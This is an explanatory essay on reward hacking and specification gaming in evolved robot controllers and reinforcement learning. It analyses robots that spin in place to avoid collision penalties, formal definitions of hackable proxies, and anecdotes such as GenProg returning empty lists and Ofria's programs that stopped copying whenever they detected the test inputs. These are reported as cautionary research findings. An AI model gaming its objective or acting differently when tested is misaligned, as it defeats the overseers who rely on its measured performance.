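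Testing robots over more trials makes the skilled robot less likely to dominate the spinning robot by luck. The skilled robot averages 0.2 collisions per trial. If collisions are independent, it has about a 37% chance of getting through five trials without one, which would let it dominate the spinning robot. Over 100 trials, the chance is practically zero.

Selecting on task time and collisions doesn't help a robot that travels, hits things and never arrives. It takes the full time limit, like the spinning robot, and has more collisions, so the spinning robot dominates it. Adding the remaining distance as a third measure would keep such robots eligible for selection, since one that gets halfway has less distance left than a spinning robot.

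The front can also include robots that no weighted sum would select. Suppose a cautious robot uses 80% of the time limit and averages 0.1 collisions per trial. No other robot in the example dominates it. With a = 1, its weighted sum is lower than the spinning robot's only if b is below 2, and lower than the skilled robot's only if b is above 4, so it is never the best of the three. As b rises, the best robot changes from skilled to spinning at b = 3.

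Trianni and López-Ibáñez compared selection on several objectives with selection on a single score in three simulated tasks, keeping the rest of the evolutionary algorithm the same. In the multi-objective runs, selection used hypervolume, the size of the region of possible results that a solution or set of solutions dominates.

The first score used in the maze was the product of motion and clearance, much like Floreano and Mondada's. It produced only robots that turned quickly on the spot at obstacles, always in the same direction. They avoided walls well, but the circuit had both left and right turns, so they got trapped in parts of it and none visited more than 20%. Floreano and Mondada's robots had driven all the way round their corridor. The newer formula left out the square root in the straightness factor, and the robot and maze were also different, so it isn't clear why the results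 differed.

With motion and clearance as separate objectives, evolution also found robots that followed the walls and explored the maze very well, though more slowly. It kept some useless ones too, including fast robots that didn't avoid obstacles and others that avoided them but didn't navigate. A designer would have to pick out the wall-followers. Trianni and López-Ibáñez identified them by the share of the maze they visited, which neither objective measured. On the original score alone, the multi-objective method had no advantage, and it less often found robots that did well on both measures.

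The second task shows more directly how robots can satisfy part of a score by doing nothing. Ten robots had to move as far as possible while staying together. They started within a circle of 1 metre radius, so a group that never moved was already close together. Under the weighted sums, evolution often got stuck on packed, stationary groups, in some runs even with 80% of the weight on motion. With separate objectives, every run produced groups that moved reasonably well and stayed together.

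In the third task, six robots had to switch off 18 lights, each of which went out only when several robots were near it at once. The score was the share of lights switched off. When each light required three robots, most runs that used this score alone made no progress, because no early group switched off any lights. Trianni and López-Ibáñez added a second objective, the average share of lights each robot visited, and every run then produced a good solution. When each light required only two robots, both methods worked about equally well.

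The choice of objectives determines whether spinning robots stay on the Pareto front. *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* also selects on two objectives. The first is the product of speed, straightness and clearance, which is zero for a spinning robot. The second rewards getting close to targets as well as touching them. Any robot that drives forward safely and ends up closer to a target would dominate the spinning one. Using collision count as a separate objective helps spinning robots stay on the front, because they always score zero collisions.

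More objectives don't necessarily help. As their number grows, fewer robots dominate each other, so the front gets larger and the designer has to choose among more candidates. The search also has to cover more kinds of behaviour, which may take more generations. Trianni and López-Ibáñez cite an earlier study by Capi, with different tasks, in which multi-objective selection performed about as well as repeated runs with different weights, though the repeated runs needed more computation.

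### How much the score should prescribe

Nelson and colleagues classify fitness functions by how much the designer must know about the solution in advance. Scoring particular behaviours, such as driving straight or turning when a front sensor detects something, requires a lot of knowledge. Scoring a combination of behaviour and partial success at the task requires less, and scoring success alone requires very little. In this classification, Capi and Doya's 30-point penalty for spinning scores a behaviour, while an arrival bonus rewards part of the task.

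A more detailed score reduces unwanted surprises but leaves less for evolution to discover. In an extreme case, Jakobi's 1998 score for an eight-legged robot specified how the legs on each side should move when the way was clear, when there was an obstacle to the left or right, and when the robot had bumped into something. A robot that turned on the spot in open space would score nothing. Nelson and colleagues describe this as a roundabout way of programming a solution the designer already knew.

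A more detailed score doesn't always produce better robots. In the box-pushing experiment by Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues, the best of the four scores was reportedly the simplest: the distance the box had moved minus half the final distance between the box and the robot. A robot that spun in place without reaching the box would score below zero.

Robots don't always evolve to use an obvious exploit. Ziegler and Banzhaf (2001) scored robots only on the difference between their two wheel speeds, and a smaller difference earned a better score. A motionless robot would have the best possible score, yet Nelson and colleagues report that controllers that could move around and avoid obstacles evolved within 160 generations. This is a good reason to test a simple score before adding penalties for exploits that may never appear.

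Recent scores still vary in how much of the robot's behavior they specify. Luo and colleagues' 2024 score rewards only progress and short paths, while the 2026 scores of NEAT-NC and of Singh and Makhabel also include terms for how the robot steers or turns.

Published work probably makes all these methods look more reliable than they are. Nelson and colleagues note that researchers seldom publish attempts that fail to produce a working controller. Trianni and López-Ibáñez add that much of the field's past work obscured how laborious it was to find a suitable fitness function. Some of the discarded fitness functions may well have produced robots that spun in place.

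## What the case shows about proxy objectives

Among robots that travel, a low collision count usually indicates good navigation, because a robot that detects walls early and steers around them hits fewer of them and also tends to arrive sooner. The count is less informative once evolution can produce robots that don't travel, since they avoid collisions without steering around anything.

In the worked example, the correlation between collisions and task time is 0.95 across the clumsy, average and skilled robots. Adding just one spinning robot reduces it to 0.28. With three, it is slightly negative, so robots with fewer collisions tend to be slower. These numbers are invented, but the correlation in a real population would presumably also fall as spinning robots spread.

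The spinning robot is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives in its usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant divided the law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The robot fits the extremal variant best, in which the relationship between the measure and the goal holds over the usual range but breaks down at extreme values. A robot that scores well because of one lucky trial is closer to the regressional variant, in which selection favours luck along with skill. The adversarial variant does not apply because it requires another agent with its own goals, and the robot's controller only turns sensor readings into wheel speeds.

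### Two definitions of a hackable score

Because one wrongly ranked pair is enough for Skalse and colleagues to call a proxy hackable, the verdict on a score depends on which behaviours are available. Suppose the designer prefers the skilled robot to the average one, the average one to the clumsy one, and any of them to the spinning robot. The cost J then gives these rankings:

| Collision weight | Ranking, best first | Spinning wrongly beats |
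|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Skilled, average, clumsy, spinning | None |
| 0.1 | Skilled, average, spinning, clumsy | Clumsy |
| 0.5 | Skilled, spinning, average, clumsy | Average and clumsy |

Without the spinning robot, all three weights give the designer's order and the score is unhackable. With it, only the lowest weight does.

A collision weight that ranks a few robots correctly can fail when there are more to choose from. Suppose the designer's preferences imply a weight of 0.02, but the score uses 0.01. One robot takes 43% of the time limit and has no collisions, while another takes 40% and has two. Their scores are 0.43 and 0.42, and lower is better, so the second robot is chosen. With the correct weight, the scores would be 0.43 and 0.44, and the first would be chosen. If task times and collision counts can vary freely, any error in the ratio of the weights puts some pair of robots in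 the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general version of this for policies, which are rules for choosing actions, like a controller. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This still holds when only policies that score close to the best are considered. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

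The result is less strict for a finite set of policies, where some imperfect but unhackable proxy almost always exists. For the four robots above, one such proxy is to score only success. The three that reach the goal get 1 point each and the spinning robot gets 0, so the score misses some differences but never ranks a worse robot above a better one. It would do so if the set also included a robot that arrives in 90% of trials with many collisions and a better one that arrives in 89% with none.

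The definition treats a difference of 0.01 in cost the same as a complete failure to navigate. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and suggest counting only pairs whose true values differ by more than some chosen amount. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. For example, at a weight of 0.1, a search that finds the average or skilled robot will still select it over the spinning one.

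Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to how designers choose a score. They start from a base policy representing the behaviour the designer has in mind. To count as a proxy, a score must correlate with the true objective across the situations and actions that occur under this policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens even to a policy with the best possible proxy score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one.

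Suppose the average robot is the base policy and the collision weight is 0.5. If evolution can produce a skilled robot, that robot has the lowest cost and the designer prefers it to the average one, so the proxy isn't hackable under the newer definition. If the best travelling robot that evolution can produce is average, spinning has the lowest cost and the proxy is hackable. In an intermediate case, skilled robots are possible but the search gets stuck on spinning, so reward hacking occurs even though the proxy isn't hackable. The 0.95 correlation in the worked example is only an analogy, because it compares whole robots rather than single situations and actions.

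Laidlaw and colleagues tested a traffic simulation with a similar flaw. A few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. When human drivers behave normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Self-driving cars trained to maximise the proxy blocked the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely. The median true score fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Like spinning in place, blocking the ramps earned a good proxy score without achieving the intended goal.

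One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score when the trained policy visits situations that are rare under the base policy. In a traffic simulation, the best version of this penalty gave a median true score of −1,150, better than the base policy and close to the −930 of a policy trained on the true objective. For a wheeled robot, the base policy could be a hand-written controller that drives to the goal. A robot that spins in place for a whole trial would then receive a large penalty, because the base policy would quickly leave that place.

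Comparing only the actions chosen at each moment would be less effective than comparing the situations a policy visits, because a slightly faster right wheel at every step is enough to turn a straight drive into a circle. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties based on visited situations generally worked better than penalties based on actions alone. They didn't test a wheeled robot on a navigation task, though, and the method requires a reasonable controller to start with.

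### Falling creatures and empty lists

Evolution has exploited flawed scores in many tasks besides navigation. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for their collection. They sorted them into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, software or hardware bugs that evolution exploited, results that exceeded expectations, and solutions that resembled those in nature. In the first group, the score rewarded something other than what the researcher intended. Lehman and colleagues consider this the most likely way for digital evolution to surprise researchers.

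In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures made of blocks. He scored them on their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds, hoping for creatures that walked or slithered. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel farther. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that it could no longer gain speed from its starting height.

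Unlike the spinning robot, these creatures did what the score measured, which was to move fast. They exploited the short trial and their starting height by falling over. A longer trial would have made falling less useful, since a creature can only fall once, but it wouldn't change the spinning robot's cost J.

The spinning robot resembles a result from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests of whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, just as a robot that stays in place avoids collisions by not travelling. In another project, the score limited programs' processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

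In all three cases, doing nothing satisfies a restriction that only makes sense alongside a task. The tests that accepted the empty list apparently didn't check whether the output contained the original numbers, which is like scoring a robot only on collisions. J does penalize failing to do the task, but the penalty can be too small.

Lehman and colleagues grouped exploits of simulator bugs separately. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, which caused physics errors that pushed the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. In later work by Cheney and colleagues, soft robots sank slightly into the ground between time steps, and the simulator pushed them back up hard enough to send them drifting across the floor. Correcting the simulator removes such exploits without changing how behavior is scored. Spinning in place doesn't depend on a simulator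 error, since a real two-wheeled robot can turn on the spot without touching anything.

A simulator bug could still make spinning look safer than it is. If the simulator checks for contact only when a robot changes position, a square robot can turn its corners through a wall and still get a collision count of zero. Running the controller on a real robot would test for this. If the robot still touches nothing, the problem is in the score or the search, but if its corners hit the wall, the problem is at least partly in the simulator.

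The line between the two groups isn't always clear. William Punch worked with physicists, using evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point. Lehman and colleagues count this as a misspecified fitness function, although the score came from a physical model that failed to rule out the arrangement.

### Whether the mistake is too obvious to matter

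A designer who notices a problem like spinning can sometimes correct it at once, as happened with Sims's falling creatures, but Peter Krcah needed more than one attempt when he bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Most experiments produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

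Charles Ofria was evolving computer programs that copied themselves, and he wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment, but the programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. He then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, and the programs evolved to perform their speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. On his third attempt, he solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

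These stories show that a higher score isn't good evidence that a correction has worked. Krcah discovered the problem only by watching the creatures, because the scores alone looked like a great improvement. The same could happen with robots. After a designer adds a reward for wheel speed, a better score may mean that the robots have started to travel, or that they are spinning faster. The stories were selected, though, so they don't show that first corrections usually fail.

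The robot did exactly what its score rewarded. This is part of the definition of specification gaming, and it means the fault lies with the score. But accepting the blame doesn't give the designer a robot that can reach the goal. The carbon project had a similar problem. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team reasonably asked in return why the physicists' model hadn't ruled that out. After the physicists corrected the model, evolution found another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration without a new form of carbon.

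The error can look foolish in hindsight. Lehman and colleagues warn about this bias and ask readers to be lenient with the original researchers. Mondada and Floreano only saw the problem with their first score when their robots drove in circles. A designer today has less excuse, because in 2009 Doncieux and colleagues were already describing a robot that turns round in a safe area as a well-known example. A designer can even use the break-even ratio to predict the problem before a run, with rough estimates of how fast the travelling robots will be and how often they will collide.

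Exploits that nobody has described are harder to foresee. In another anecdote, evolution produced an optical design twice as good as two earlier solutions that researchers had thought were probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues explain that fitness functions often leave out things that experts take for granted. The optical designers presumably knew that nobody could use such a lens, but had no reason to write this down.

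The strongest objection is that anecdotes don't show how often any of this happens. The 32 stories came from a request for surprising results, and nobody counted the ordinary runs that produced none. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues that found reward hacking in five of nine settings. But Pan and colleagues built the proxy rewards by hand to test for it, so their result doesn't estimate how often reward hacking happens with scores that designers write in good faith. Skalse and colleagues also say that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice, with some care.

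### Collision penalties in recent robot navigation

*Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, calls the "freezing robot problem" common among planners trained by reinforcement learning. In a crowd, nearly every nearby action can look risky, so the robot stops or moves far too cautiously. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a collision penalty often makes a robot so cautious that it finds its target no more reliably. In the first stage of its method, the robot explores without the penalty while a separate program learns to predict collisions. The second stage adds the penalty, which is close to raising the collision weight in steps.

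How often navigation fails in this way varies greatly between methods. *TASC* (2026) presents a navigation method for service robots among simulated pedestrians. Its robots ran out of time in fewer than 1.5% of trials, but with ten pedestrians about one trial in six ended in a collision with a pedestrian. The paper treats the collisions as the more important problem for real use. It compares these results with published figures for another method, MODSRL:

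| MODSRL setting | Timeouts with 10 pedestrians | Timeouts with 15 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed environment | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Random environment | 12.8% | 38.2% |

A robot that timed out may have frozen or circled, or it may have been slow or taken a long detour. The two methods also had different time limits and routes, so the figures don't show that a particular collision penalty caused the timeouts. They do suggest that failure to arrive can be rare or very common, depending on the method and the environment.

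The collisions in *TASC* also show that staying in place isn't always safe. In simulations with ten pedestrians, the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second in 38% of collisions, and the pedestrian was approaching faster than the robot in 78%. In most of the collisions, a simulated pedestrian walked into a robot they had seen. A robot that spins in such a crowd would also have collisions.

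If the spinning robot has s collisions per trial, its cost rises from a to a + bs. A travelling robot with c collisions then has the lower cost if

b(c − s) < a(1 − f)

If pedestrians bump into a spinning robot 1.5 times per trial, the average robot's break-even ratio rises from 0.3 to 1.2. The average robot collides twice per trial, so if pedestrians bump into the spinning robot at least that often, the average robot wins at any weights. Spinning is therefore more likely to win among fixed obstacles than among people who don't give way.

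*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) describes robots spinning under a reward that also penalises collisions. In the study, groups of simulated two-wheeled robots explored a university corridor using cameras. The researchers first trained a controller to navigate on its own, then used evolution to improve it for groups. At each step, a robot gained 5 points for driving forward or 0.5 for turning, and lost 1 for stopping or 10 for a collision. In preliminary trials with other values, a lower collision penalty made the robots reckless, and a very small penalty for stopping made them stand still. When turning earned too much, they spun continuously in place and visited far less of the corridor.

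Under the final values, a robot that only turns gets 0.5 points per step. If a collision replaces the usual reward for a step, a robot that always drives forward and collides in a fraction q of its steps averages 5 − 15q points per step, so it outscores turning if it collides in fewer than 30% of its steps. If turning earned 4 points per step, the limit would be about 7%. This calculation leaves out the rule that a trial ends after too many collisions, which would favor turning even more.

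In this documented case, robots turned on the spot, and the collision penalty presumably contributed. But the score also rewarded turning and included neither a goal nor a task time, so it is closer to the heading reward that kept Kuhlmann and colleagues' robot rotating than to the cost J.

*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) tests the weights more directly, though for a car that has to recover from a skid while avoiding obstacles. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 and leaving the others unchanged lowered the success rate. The researchers suggest that the heavier weight made the program too cautious. Halving the weight on progress also lowered the success rate, but the largest drop came from halving the weight on the terms that helped stabilise the car, so balancing safety against progress was only part of the problem.

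Singh and Makhabel warn that if the collision penalty is too weak, their maze program can learn to slide along the walls, which fails when a realistic walking robot has to follow the program's commands. Many designers therefore keep a substantial penalty and add a reward for moving. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a car-like robot to get out of dead ends, deducts 100 points for a collision and 500 for a crash. It also adds the robot's speed and turning rate to the reward at every step to discourage freezing.

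A robot that can turn on the spot could earn points from the reward's second term without going anywhere. Turning at 1 radian per second would earn it 1 point per step, so after 500 steps it would have as many points as it would get for escaping. The original experiment doesn't have this problem because a car can't turn on the spot, but the problem could arise if a designer used the same reward for a two-wheeled robot.

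*X-NavDP* (2026), another navigation method, uses a safer rule. It penalises a robot that moves less than 0.2 metres in six seconds and ends the trial after 12 seconds without movement. If the software measures the robot's change in position rather than how far its wheels have rolled, the rule penalises a robot that spins in place, however fast it turns. A robot that drives in a wide circle may still avoid the penalty.

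### When turning or waiting is the right behaviour

Any penalty for turning or staying in place can also discourage useful behaviour. *Evolutionary Robots* (Floreano and Urzelai, 2000) describes a Khepera robot with a gripper that evolved to collect ping-pong balls. Its front infrared sensors were too coarse to tell a ball from a wall. The best robots drove backwards until they detected something, then turned on the spot until they faced it. If it was a ball, they picked it up; otherwise, they resumed driving backwards.

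Turning moved the object across several neighbouring sensors, and their combined readings let the robot tell balls from walls. The researchers hadn't expected this strategy. A score that penalised every turn or rewarded only forward driving might have prevented it. For a few seconds, this robot would look just like one that spins to avoid collisions, but it goes on to collect balls.

A robot can also succeed by waiting. Floreano and Urzelai describe experiments in which a predator robot evolved together with a faster prey robot and was scored on how quickly it caught the prey. Nearly all the evolved predators did very badly when the researchers measured how close they stayed to the prey. The predators waited beside a wall or attacked only when the prey was moving in a suitable direction. A predator that always tried to get closer would mostly have failed, because it was slower than the prey.

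Floreano and Urzelai use this result to argue against scores that prescribe how a robot should behave. They call a fitness function more explicit if it imposes more conditions, and use the number of terms as a rough measure. Each extra term needs a weight, and may also create local optima or cause the bootstrap problem. The terms also reflect an outside observer's idea of the solution, which may not suit the robot's sensors and motors. The battery experiment had already moved away from prescriptive scoring by using a simpler score and a richer environment.

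The opposing view is that a loose score leaves more room for exploits, and Floreano and Urzelai themselves give an example. They imagine a legged robot scored only on the current sent to its motors and on keeping its belly off the floor. They acknowledge that such a score might well produce robots that "dance" without getting very far. A dancing robot, like a spinning one, keeps its motors busy and avoids contact that would lower its score.

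Whether a score is safe depends more on whether a robot can score well without doing the task than on how many terms the score has. The cost J has two terms and can still favour spinning. The predators were scored on a single measure, which no robot could satisfy without catching its prey.

A richer environment can help, as the battery did, but doesn't guarantee success. The robots of Gomes and colleagues also had to recharge to survive, and evolution still got stuck in a third of the runs.
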